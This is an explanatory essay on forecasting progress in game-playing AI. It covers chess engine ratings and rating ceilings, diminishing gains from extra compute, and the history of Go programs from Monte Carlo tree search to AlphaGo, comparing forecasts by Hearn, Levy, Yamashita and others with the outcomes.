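The same data include games at a sixth of that length. With balanced openings, Stockfish 17's lead was 108 points in the short games and 72 in the long ones. But the developers also estimated that, to play as well as the newer version, the older one needed about 6 times as much time in the short games and about 16 times as much in the long ones, so by that measure the newer version's advantage more than doubled.

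### The rating of perfect play

If chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, then a good enough engine will sometimes draw even against a perfect opponent. These draws create a rating ceiling, the highest rating that perfect play could reach against a given pool of opponents. Regan showed that very few draws are enough to limit a rating. If a human rated 2800 draws one game in fifty against an engine and loses the rest, the human scores 1%, and the engine can't be rated above about 3600. To be rated 4000, the engine could allow only one draw in 500 games.

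The same calculation works for engines. In 2014 the best were rated about 3300. Regan suggested that they might already be able to draw one game in five against any opponent, which would put the ceiling below 3700. Regan's seminar notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (University at Buffalo, 2025), make the stronger assumption that Stockfish 17, with a little randomness so that nobody can prepare for it, would score at least 25% against anyone. The ceiling would then be about 200 points above Stockfish, in the 3800s, and Regan considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable range.

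No one can test this assumption without a perfect opponent, and the estimated ceiling depends heavily on it. If Stockfish would score only 5% against such an opponent, the ceiling would be 510 points above Stockfish instead of 200. At 1%, it would be 800 points above.

Extending trends gives a much wider range of estimates. A participant in the forum discussion *Perfect play* drew a straight line through the draw rates of evenly matched engines and reached 100% draws at a rating of about 4400. A similar line through human and engine games together reaches 100% at about 5240. Draw rates might well level off before 100%, in which case neither figure would mean much. Extending an engine's measured gain of 66 points per extra ply to a search that reaches the end of the game gives about 6900 if games last 80 plies and 10,000 if they last 128. This assumes that the gain per ply stays constant,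 but Heinz had already found it shrinking at 12 plies.

Regan also extrapolated from move quality, using lines that relate players' ratings to how often they choose an engine's top-ranked move and to the average size of their errors. Complete agreement corresponds to a rating above 5000, but zero error corresponds to 3193 in games from late 2024, which is below the ratings of existing engines. Regan attributes this low figure to the engine used to evaluate the moves, which was running in a fast mode at a strength of about 3100 to 3200 and so could not reliably identify better play than its own.

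Perfect players can differ in strength against fallible opponents. Many moves keep the draw from a drawn position, and a perfect player could choose any of them. If it chose at random, it would never lose but might allow weak opponents easy draws. A fallible engine that sets difficult problems could then finish above it. Muller, a chess programmer, makes this point in *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*. The ceiling in chess therefore remains an estimate, though researchers have seen programs reach the ceiling on small Hex boards, where computers can work out perfect play.

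### Gains from doubling the computing power

Thompson's early matches with Belle had suggested that added compute brings smaller and smaller gains in playing strength, and later tests showed this much more clearly. In a 2013 test, the engine Houdini 3 played itself, with one side allowed to search twice as many positions per move. The table shows every second step.

| Positions searched per move | Elo gain from the doubling |
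|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

The eleven doublings together added 1,920 points. A forecaster who had measured only the first and assumed the rest would each add as much would have expected 3,333.

A similar test of Stockfish 8 in 2021 started with 90 seconds of thinking time a game and halved it repeatedly. The first halving lowered the engine's rating by only 14 points, while halvings at very small searches lowered it far more. The 14-point figure comes from 100 games, so its margin of error is at least 30 points either way, but the rest of the curve has the same shape as Houdini's. Chess programmers often quote a gain of about 70 points per doubling. In these tests the gain fell below that at around a million positions per move for Stockfish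 8 and only beyond four million for Houdini 3, so the rule holds over a limited range that differs between engines.

Some of the flattening comes from draws. When Schröder gave one copy of Stockfish 9 twice as much time as another, the copy with more time led by 109 rating points in games with 15 seconds for 40 moves, but by only 45 in games with 20 minutes. Draws rose from 55% to 67%. Its advantage seems to have shrunk even without the draws, since it won about five games for each loss at the fast speed and only 2.3 at the slow one. The slow match had just 100 games, 33 of them decisive.

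### A modern program on a 1997 computer

These curves can be used to estimate how a newer program would have played on older machines. Stockfish 8, from 2016, was rated about 3400 under tournament conditions. Slowed to the speed of a 1997 home computer, it would still rate about 3000. HIARCS 6.0, which led the Swedish list at the end of 1997, was rated 2418 on a somewhat slower home computer, so nearly 600 points of the progress since then seem to have come from better methods. By the same estimate, Stockfish 8 running on a type of processor sold in 1994 would have been level with Kasparov.

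Matching an engine's speed to a particular year requires some judgment. For instance, one popular 1999 processor ran Stockfish 8 twenty times as fast as a slow one from 1995. But the estimate is consistent with Grace's rough conclusion that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in computer chess.

A forecaster who plotted ratings against hardware speed would have credited hardware with both halves of the rating gain. The plot also would not have shown that a home computer could already play at the champion's level with the right program. A large improvement in method could have raised ratings by several hundred points at any time in the 1990s, without new hardware. The improvements instead came in many small steps over two decades.

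Programmers in 1997 probably couldn't have written Stockfish 8, however much they knew about chess. According to Schröder, developers only began testing each change with 10,000 or more very fast games in about 2011 or 2012. This testing takes a lot of computing power, so some of the gains in method also depended on better hardware.

### AlphaZero and neural networks

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match after learning chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It judged positions with a large neural network, while Stockfish used a formula that people had built and refined by hand. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, mentions a training time of about nine hours on Google's hardware. This was an enormous jump in how quickly a top-level evaluation could be developed.

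AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish was modest in Elo terms. Most of the games in their match were draws, so AlphaZero scored less than 75%, which corresponds to a lead of less than 191 points. At the Swedish list's usual pace, engines gain that much in under three and a half years. Two years later, Stockfish's developers rated Stockfish 11, which still had no neural network, 150 Elo above the version that had lost to AlphaZero.

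Forecasts based on search speed would have been much less accurate. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In 2020 Chess.com ran a 600-game tournament between Leela, Stockfish 11 and a new version of Stockfish with a neural network, and found them quite comparable in strength. Chess.com's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* implies that Leela examined about 100,000 positions a second and the traditional Stockfish about 100 million. The old rule of 77 points per doubling would have put Leela nearly 770 points behind. Leela's network does far more calculation for each position, so the two engines were much closer in computing power than in positions searched.

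The new version of Stockfish kept its fast alpha-beta search but replaced its evaluation with a small neural network that runs on ordinary processors. To save time, it recalculates only the parts of the network that each move affects. It still searched only half as many positions a second as before, but its more accurate evaluation made it stronger overall, by an amount that depends on the test.

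| Comparison | Conditions | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| New evaluation against old | 60,000 games, 10 seconds a side | 93 |
| New evaluation against old | 40,000 games, 20 seconds a side, 8 processor threads | 89 |
| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11 | 5 seconds a side, unbalanced openings | 174 |
| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11 | 5 seconds a side, more balanced openings | 174 or 217, depending on the set |
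| Swedish list's leader in 2020 (Stockfish 12) over its leader in 2019 (Stockfish 10) | Tournament speed | 44 |

The first two results come from Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, published in August 2020, and the next two from the project's later tests. The new evaluation won 2.8 games for every loss in the first test and 4.8 in the second, but the two results look almost the same because the second test had more draws.

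In the five-second tests, Stockfish gained 50 to 60 points a year between version 7 in January 2016 and version 11 in January 2020. Version 12 followed less than eight months later, so its gain was a jump of about two and a half to three years' progress. A participant in the forum discussion *SPCC* similarly guessed at the time that the old evaluation would need about three years to catch up. The Swedish list showed no jump, since version 12 gained 44 points there, less than an average year's progress.

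Progress in fast games also sped up afterwards. Stockfish versions 13 to 15 added another 174 to 222 points in under twenty months, roughly double the old rate. But the Swedish list's top rating rose by only eight points in the two years after 2020. Slow testing may partly explain the small rise, because Stockfish 13 still led the list at the end of 2021, when version 14 was already out.

### Top ratings in 2026

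The rating lists of 2026 disagree by hundreds of points, even about the same engine.

| List | Engine | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CCRL Fischer Random, September | Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 |
| CCRL Fischer Random, September | Stockfish 18 | 4093 |
| CCRL Chess324, September | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| CCRL Blitz, May | Stockfish 17.1 on 8 cores | 3792 |
| CEGT, February | Stockfish 18 on one core | 3612 |

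The CEGT figure comes from Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, the Blitz figure from CCRL (2026) and the others from Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. In Fischer Random and Chess324, the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled positions. CCRL began testing Stockfish 19 in September, and Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points over version 18.

Each rating list sets its own zero point by giving some engine or group of engines a chosen rating. The lists use different opponents, openings, time limits and numbers of cores, all of which change the rating gaps between engines. Human players can no longer provide a common reference because, as Stockfish's developers point out, a person would have to play an engine long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins.

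Hardware is also hard to standardise. CCRL adjusts its time limits to the speed of one particular processor, but engines like Leela run on graphics cards, which have no exact equivalent among ordinary processors. In TCEC, Stockfish can use 512 processor threads while Leela has eight graphics cards. Schröder asks whether this is fair in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*.

In August 2026 Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, predicted that nothing would ever exceed 4000 Elo, because a player of that strength could steer any game to a draw. Just over two weeks later, CCRL's Fischer Random list had sixteen engines above 4000. Friedel was writing about ordinary chess and the conventional scale, so this doesn't refute him, but a forecast of a rating ceiling can be checked only if the forecaster specifies which rating list it applies to.

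## Go from 2006 to 2015: forecasts in handicap stones and grades

Chess forecasters could count on faster computers to make programs stronger, but this was hardly true in Go before 2006. Nick Wedd, who kept a public record of games between people and Go programs, estimates in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* that extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, while chess programs could use it to search deeper.

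### Why faster hardware did so little

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, note that a Go position can have more than 250 legal moves, compared with roughly 40 in chess. Even with alpha-beta pruning at its best, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 in Go and by about 6 in chess. An eight-ply search would cover nearly four billion Go positions, well over 1,000 times as many as in chess, and doubling the machine's speed would add only a quarter of a ply to a Go search.

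Evaluating positions was an even bigger problem. A chess program gets a useful estimate by adding up the values of the pieces. In Go, a single stone is worth very little. The outcome depends on which groups of stones will survive, and fights all over the board can affect that. Nobody had found a formula that judged this well, so a deeper search ended in positions that the program still misjudged.

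Go programs improved before 2006 because programmers gave them more knowledge of the game. From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation in Taiwan ran a yearly tournament and offered the winning program prizes for beating strong young players at smaller and smaller handicaps. According to computer-go.info, programs won the prize for 17 stones in 1991, those for 15 and 13 stones in 1995, and the one for 11 stones in 1997. The handicap fell by an average of one stone a year, and extending that trend would have predicted even games by about 2008. But the winning programs of 1998, 1999 and 2000 lost all nine of their games at nine stones, and no program ever won the nine-stone prize.

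These handicaps were also a poor guide to strength, because the young players hardly knew the programs. HandTalk won its 1997 prize against trainee professionals, whom Wedd treats as amateur 6 dans. An 11-stone handicap against a 6 dan implies a strength of about 6 kyu. The following year Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu who had studied HandTalk's weaknesses over many games, beat it after giving it at least 17 stones, which implies 22 kyu or worse. Gailly played the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but that can hardly explain a difference of 16 grades. Few better measurements exist from the period. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, as warning that early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

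### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Monte Carlo tree search needs no evaluation function. The program plays many games from a position to the end with random moves and counts how often it wins. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, 73% of the random games after move A end in a win, compared with 54% after move B. Move A is probably better, and the program needs only the rules of the game to make this comparison.

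The program keeps a tree of positions in memory, and for each one it stores the number of visits and the number of wins. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Starting from the position on the board, it follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through in the tree, and forgets the random moves.
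4. It adds a new position to the edge of the tree.

In the first step, the program has to balance trying moves that have done well against trying moves it knows little about. A widely used rule, called UCT, comes from a paper that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in September 2006. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give it in this form:

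score of a move = w/n + √(2 ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those tries that led to a win for the player making it, and N is the number of visits to the position before the move. The program tries the move with the highest score. Suppose it has visited a position 100 times, and move A has won 56 of 80 tries and move B 10 of 20. Move A scores 0.70 + 0.34 = 1.04 and move B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the program tries B next, even though B has a lower win rate. If B keeps losing, its score soon falls below A's. Over many tries, the tree grows deep along the good moves and stays shallow elsewhere.

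When time runs out, the program plays the move it has tried most often. A move that won 7 of 10 tries has a better record than one that won 65,000 of 100,000, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that ten tries are too few to trust.

The random games give better estimates if the moves are a little less random. MoGo, a program by researchers in France, looked at the eight points around the previous move and played on one of them if the stones there matched a known pattern. Gelly, Wang and colleagues report in *MoGo* the program's results against the older GNU Go with 70,000 simulations per move, probably on the small 9-by-9 board. With purely random moves, MoGo won 46.9% of the games. Improved versions won 65% in August 2006 and 81% in November. The rise from August to November is worth about 144 Elo points, with no increase in simulations per move.

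Monte Carlo tree search also let Go programs benefit from faster hardware. More simulations make the estimates more reliable and the tree deeper, and many processors can run simulations at the same time. Forecasters could now measure how the strength of Go programs changed with compute, as they had done for chess.

### Handicap games and server ranks

On 7 August 2008, MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, an 8 dan professional, with a nine-stone handicap at the US Go Congress. MoGo ran on a supercomputer with 800 nodes of four cores each. The table shows this game and some later ones on the full 19-by-19 board, all from Wedd's list.

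| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap (stones) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | MoGo | 9 | Program won |
| September 2008 | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | MoGo | 7 | Kim won both games |
| December 2008 | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | Crazy Stone | 7 | Program won |
| February 2009 | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | MoGo | 7 | Chou won 3, program won 1 |
| August 2011 | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | Zen | 5 | Program won |
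| March 2012 | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | Zen | 5, then 4 | Program won both |
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | Crazy Stone and Zen | 4 | One win for each side |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | Crazy Stone and Zen | 4 | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | DolBaram | 4 | Program won |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | Crazy Stone | 3 | Cho won |
| November 2015 | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | DolBaram | 4, 5, then 6 | Lian won at 4 and 5, program won at 6 |

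The handicap at which a program could beat a 9 dan professional fell from seven stones to four between 2009 and 2012, then stayed at four for the next three years. On the 9-by-9 board, which has far fewer possible moves, the program Fuego beat Chou without a handicap in August 2009.

Ranks on the Go server KGS follow a similar course. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) lists Zen at 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. John Tromp, an amateur of 1 or 2 dan, bet in 1997 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go 4–0, but lost to Zen 3–1 in 2012.

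A version of Zen that played very fast games reached 6 dan in March 2012. Members of a Go forum then voted on how long a program would take to reach a steady 7 dan (yoyoma, 2012, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*). Of the 27 voters, 22 expected it within two years. One participant extended the recent trend and predicted that even the slower-playing version would reach 7 dan by September 2012. Zen first reached 7 dan in January 2016, after nearly four years, and none of the voters had chosen the range of three to five years.

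KGS ranks also somewhat overstate programs' strength. People make more blunders in fast games than programs do, and the fast version of Zen reached 5 dan about half a year before the slow one. Some European players thought a 5 dan on KGS was only about a 3 dan in their own tournaments. In slow, even games against the German 6 dan Franz-Josef Dickhut, Crazy Stone lost 3–1 in 2014, and Zen lost 3–1 in 2015.

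### Wedd's graph

To plot games with different handicaps and opponents on one graph, Wedd converted them all to amateur grades. He assumed that one amateur grade equals one handicap stone, and that a stone has the same value at every level. He counted a professional grade as a third of a stone, with professional 1 dan at amateur 6⅓ dan and professional 9 dan at amateur 9 dan. He counted a handicap of n stones as n − ½, because the first stone is worth only half a move.

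By these rules, MoGo's win over Kim implies a grade of 8⅔ − 8½ = ⅙, on a scale where 1 dan is 1 and 1 kyu is 0. Zen's win over Takemiya with a four-stone handicap implies 9 − 3½ = 5½ dan, which agrees well with its KGS rank that month and suggests that the conversion was reasonable for amateur grades. Between the two wins, programs gained more than five stones in under four years.

The graph shows each game as a shaded band. When a person of known strength lost to a program, Wedd shaded all strengths at least one stone below the person's handicap-adjusted strength, because the program was unlikely to be that weak. When the person won, he shaded all strengths at least one stone above it. Overlapping bands narrow the likely range, although luck can strongly affect a single game. Wedd also treated different national and server grades as equal and compared programs on very different hardware,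 including two-core laptops at one event in November 2014.

The assumptions matter most at the top of the graph. The nine professional grades are separated by eight steps of a third of a stone, so they span only 2⅔ stones. A program that could just beat the weakest professionals would therefore appear very close to the world champion. If a stone is worth 200 to 300 Elo points at that level, 2⅔ stones is about 530 to 800 points. A program that gained roughly 50 points a year, as chess programs did before 1997, would take 11 to 16 years to cover that distance.

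### Hearn's 32 years

Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, made a forecast from hardware on the day's best evidence. He did the calculation after the Kim match in August 2008 and repeated it on a computer Go mailing list in February 2009, when he was preparing a talk. One of MoGo's programmers had told him that with twice the computing power, MoGo won 63% of its games against its normal version, and that this seemed to continue as the power increased. Hearn's steps were as follows:

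- A 63% score is worth about half a stone, so one stone takes two doublings, or four times the computing power.
- Computing power doubles about every two years, so one stone takes four years.
- Kim thought that a game against MoGo would be hard for him at eight stones, so the program was about eight stones behind.
- Eight stones at four years each takes 32 years.

A supercomputer of the same class would therefore match Kim in 2040. A 63% score is equivalent to 400 × log10(0.63/0.37), or about 92 Elo points. At 92 points per doubling, the 16 doublings needed to make up eight stones add nearly 1,480 points and require about 65,000 times the computing power. In an even game, MoGo's odds against Kim in 2008 would have been about 1 in 5,000. The expected gain was 46 points a year, very close to the rate in chess.

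Hearn said his estimate was optimistic because it assumed that each doubling would keep bringing the same gain, and that gains against a weaker MoGo would carry over to other opponents. He also considered it pessimistic because it assumed no improvement in the Monte Carlo method. He guessed that better methods might take a decade off the total, but the remaining time still seemed surprisingly long to him, since he found ten years intuitively reasonable.

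Others on the mailing list thought he had been too pessimistic. One participant argued that MoGo was far from the best possible program and that new methods would bring considerable improvements within ten years. He or she added that if computing power doubled every 18 months, the 32 years would shrink to 24. The largest machines of 2008 had 65,000 to 128,000 processors, and the participant believed MoGo had used 800 cores. With each stone requiring four times the computing power, moving to such a machine would immediately gain three to four stones. If MoGo had used 3,200 cores, as Wedd's list implies, it would gain two to three. The participant concluded that ten years was more likely than 32. In February 2009 another participant noted that a program had just beaten a professional with a seven-stone handicap, and thought programs would reach professional level within 20 years.

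### What went wrong in the calculation

The largest error by far was assuming that the method would stay the same. Zen beat Takemiya in 2012 on four ordinary computers with 22 cores in total, less than a hundredth as many as MoGo had used. By Hearn's rule, having fewer cores should have made Zen about 3.6 stones weaker, while faster processors should have made it 0.9 stones stronger. It should have needed a handicap of almost 11 stones against a player of Kim's strength, but it beat Takemiya with four. Better methods would then account for about seven stones in less than four years.

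That estimate is probably too high, because MoGo may have gained much less from its thousands of cores than the rule assumes. If the extra cores had been worth nothing, the methods would account for about three stones. Even that is more than the two and a half stones, or one decade, that Hearn had allowed for better methods over the whole period. Both figures rest on a few games, and either could be off by a stone or more. Still, an early sign of better methods came only four months after the Kim match, when Crazy Stone, running on a single eight-core computer, beat a 4 dan professional with a seven-stone handicap.

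The assumption of a constant gain per doubling was wrong in the opposite direction. In 2010 Bourki and colleagues, who worked on MoGo, tested the program on the full board against a copy of itself with half as many simulations. The table shows the Elo gains calculated from their scores.

| Simulations per move | Score with twice as many | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 |
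| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 |

The gain fell steeply, as it had for chess engines. If it had then stayed at 60 points per doubling, closing a gap of 1,480 points would have taken nearly 25 doublings, or about 49 years. Bourki and colleagues add that gains against people or other kinds of program are much smaller than in self-play.

They also found that more computing power didn't help in some capturing races, in which two groups surround each other and one must capture the other to survive. In one position, Black had already won the race and needed to play elsewhere, which even a beginner could see. MoGo chose a good move every time with 1,000 simulations, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. A single bad move like this can lose a game, so hardware alone would probably have taken longer than Hearn's 32 years to produce a professional-level program.

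Hearn's use of a constant value for a stone, 185 Elo points at every level, made less difference to the final date. By de Vos's figures from European tournaments, a stone is worth about 100 points at 1 dan, 200 at 7 dan and possibly up to 300 among professionals. The eight stones from MoGo's level to Kim's then come to about 1,150 to 1,315 points, which would take 25 to 28 years at 92 points per doubling. This estimate assumes that grades are spaced the same way for programs as for human players.

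The timing of the individual stones would change much more. At a steady 46 points a year, a program at 1 dan would gain its next stone in about two years, but a program at professional level would need four to six and a half years. This may explain part of the standstill after 2012, but it can't easily explain all of it, since programs that had gained about a stone a year should still have gained another one or two by 2015.

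Finally, Hearn assumed a constant budget, with a supercomputer comparable to MoGo's and no larger research effort. Each fourfold increase in hardware spending would have brought the date forward by four years. A bigger team could also have found better methods sooner, which the calculation does not account for. Around early 2015, the game developer Alex Champandard attended a gathering of game AI experts who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) cites this as evidence that the later result did not surprise everyone.

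### Forecasts from judgement and forecasts from trends

David Levy based his forecast of the 1997 chess match on a measured trend, but he had no such trend for Go. He correctly predicted that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994, and afterwards he often said that programs would reach world champion level around 2035. In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he gives two reasons. Go has 361 possible first moves, compared with 20 in chess. Strong Go players also often can't explain why a move is good, so programmers could not put their knowledge into a program. Monte Carlo tree search had already avoided much of this second problem, and programs that learned from examples later avoided it in another way. Levy admitted his mistake in early 2016 and said that he had not accounted for Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, taking up Go.

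Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, also relied on judgement. When a *Wired* journalist asked him in spring 2014 when a program would win without a handicap, he answered, "I think maybe ten years", and said he didn't like making predictions (*The Mystery of Go*, 2014). His estimate was reasonable given the previous two years, since his program was still playing professionals with a four-stone handicap. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had also predicted about ten years in 2007. Hsu's date was about a year off, but he had expected alpha-beta search to succeed and Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role.

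Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a simple form of poker, was more optimistic. At a conference in 2015, Brundage asked him how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program, and Bowling said five years at most. This was also a judgement, and it was right, but it gave only a latest date, which is easier to get right than a particular year.

Go players were less optimistic. In June 2015, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015) polled 21 forum members, and 18 chose 2025 or later. One participant called the date unpredictable because programs had made their largest gains through new ideas. By this participant's account, rule-based programs had reached about 6 kyu, Monte Carlo tree search had quickly raised the level to about 1 kyu, and years of tuning had then brought it to 6 dan. The participant suggested that neural networks, which Go programmers had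 begun to try in late 2014, might bring the next advance if combined with tree search.

Brundage reports that in 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best people in four years. The table compares his forecast and the others with the date of AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, March 2016.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
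|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Hsu | About 2017 | Judgement | About a year too late |
| 2008 | Hearn | Level with Kim in 2040 | Gain from computing power | 24 years too late |
| 2011 | Yamashita | 2015 | Trend in program strength | About a year too early |
| 2014 | Coulom | Maybe 2024 | Judgement | About eight years too late |
| 2015 | Bowling | 2020 at the latest | Judgement | Correct |
| Until early 2016 | Levy | About 2035 | Judgement | 19 years too late |

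Yamashita and Hearn both extrapolated from measurements, but the dates they forecast are 25 years apart. Yamashita's trend covered all of the programs' progress, including gains from better methods, while Hearn's covered only gains from hardware. Forecasting from search speed had given too early a date in chess, but it gave a date far too late in Go because most of the progress there did not come from hardware.

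Yamashita was also lucky in his timing. Brundage points out that the trend in KGS ranks slowed afterwards, and that Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the forecast in early 2015. We can estimate how much later from the handicap games. Programs first beat a 9 dan professional with seven stones in February 2009 and with four in March 2012. By Wedd's rule they then had 3½ stones to go, and at the same rate they would have reached an even game in autumn 2015. But in June 2015 the record was still four stones. A line from 2009 to that month rises by less than half a stone a year and reaches an even game in late 2022, so three more years of data would have made the forecast about seven years later and much less accurate.

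Forecasting in Elo would also have changed the date. By de Vos's figures, the three stones gained from 2009 to 2012 were worth about 385 points. The remaining 3½ were worth about 650 to 850, depending on the value of a stone among professionals. A forecaster extending the Elo trend in 2012 would have expected an even game between 2017 and 2019. The forecast in stones was closer, even though Elo is the better scale for predicting results. But by 2015 programs had fallen well behind the stone forecast, and they caught up only after DeepMind introduced a new method and used far more computing power.

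## AlphaGo, 2015 to 2017: the size of the jump on each scale

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2 dan professional, 5 games to 0. It was the first program to beat a professional in an even game on the full board. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, and in March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4 to 1. In January 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, finished a series of 60 online games against top professionals, having won them all. That May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3 to 0.

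### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, as Zen and Crazy Stone did, but two neural networks guided its search. A neural network is a large formula whose numbers a training program adjusts, over millions of examples, until the formula's outputs come close to the right answers. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how DeepMind trained both networks.

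The policy network gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the player's move in about 28 million positions from games by KGS players of 6 to 9 dan. The best version predicted 57% of the moves in positions it had not seen. DeepMind then let a copy play against earlier versions of itself and made the winner's moves more probable. The copy beat the original in over 80% of games. The search still worked better with the original, presumably because it imitated people, who consider a wider range of good moves.

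The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on positions from the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated over 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each, which changed the error to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

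During a game, AlphaGo explored the move with the highest value of

Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions the move has led to, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves in the position. After 100 tries, an untried move with a probability of 20% gets a bonus of 10, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.05. Plain UCT has to try every legal move at least once, but AlphaGo could ignore most of them. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

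### The ratings and the games behind them

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and the best available programs, with five seconds a move. It also gave some opponents four handicap stones.

| Program | Hardware | KGS grade | Elo | Elo with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 graphics processors (GPUs) | none | 3140 | |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | none | 2890 | |
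| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 6 dan | 1929 | 2526 |
| Zen | 8 processors | 6 dan | 1888 | 2413 |
| Pachi | 16 processors | 2 dan | 1298 | 1756 |
| Fuego | 16 processors | none | 1148 | |
| GNU Go | 1 processor | 5 kyu | 431 | |

The one-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 even games, or 99.8%. A score this lopsided is a poor measure of strength because a single game can change the estimate so much. Against a single opponent, it would mean a lead of about 1,080 rating points, and one more loss would have cut that to about 960.

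The handicap games are more informative. AlphaGo won 77% of them against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. DeepMind kept the usual compensation for the second player, so four stones amounted to three free moves. These raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, Zen's by 525 and Pachi's by 458. A free move was therefore worth 150 to 200 points, and more to the stronger programs, as in human games. Crazy Stone was still 364 points behind with three free moves, so the one-machine AlphaGo was about five stones stronger than Crazy Stone, and the larger version about six.

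DeepMind placed the programs on a human scale by fixing Fan Hui's rating at 2908, his value on a public list of professional ratings. Only ten games linked him to the programs, five formal and five faster and informal, and AlphaGo won eight of them. A score of 8 to 2 corresponds to a lead of 241 points, which puts AlphaGo at 3149, almost exactly its published rating. But that result is also compatible with a true expected score anywhere from 49% to 94%, so all the programs' ratings could be about 250 points too high or too low compared with people's, though the gaps between programs would stay the same.

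*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) added three more versions to this scale. It rated AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, at 3739, AlphaGo Master at 4858, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, at 5185. The 2015 version, now called AlphaGo Fan, was rated 3144. AlphaGo Lee's rating again depends heavily on a single match. Lee Sedol had about 3518 points on the professional list, and adding 241 for a 4–1 win gives 3759, close to the published 3739.

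Ratings from games between versions of one program tend to be too high. A new version may often beat its predecessor because it handles a few situations better, but those situations rarely arise against outside opponents. In the forum discussion *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* (2016), a Go programmer with the handle pasky wrote that a 75% score against an older version can shrink to 52% against an unrelated program. Those scores correspond to Elo gains of 191 and 14 points.

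The forum members were discussing a DeepMind slide that apparently rated AlphaGo Lee near 4500 and included a warning about self-play. One of them calculated that a program rated 4000 would have had a 78% chance of beating Lee Sedol 5–0. DeepMind's later rating of 3739 takes into account the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because Silver and colleagues found AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high without them.

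The ratings of Master and Zero include no games against humans. If Master's 60 human opponents had an average rating of 3500, its perfect record implies with 95% confidence that its rating against human players was at least about 4000. Only games against DeepMind's own programs support the other 850 or so points of its rating. Even the 4000 minimum applies only to ordinary play, since people later learned to beat very strong Go programs by exploiting particular blind spots.

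### What the hardware added

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, giving it two seconds per move. The single-machine versions all ran 40 search threads.

| GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 |
| 2 | 2738 |
| 4 | 2850 |
| 8 | 2890 |
| 64, many machines | 2937 |
| 112, many machines | 3079 |
| 176, many machines | 3140 |
| 280, many machines | 3168 |

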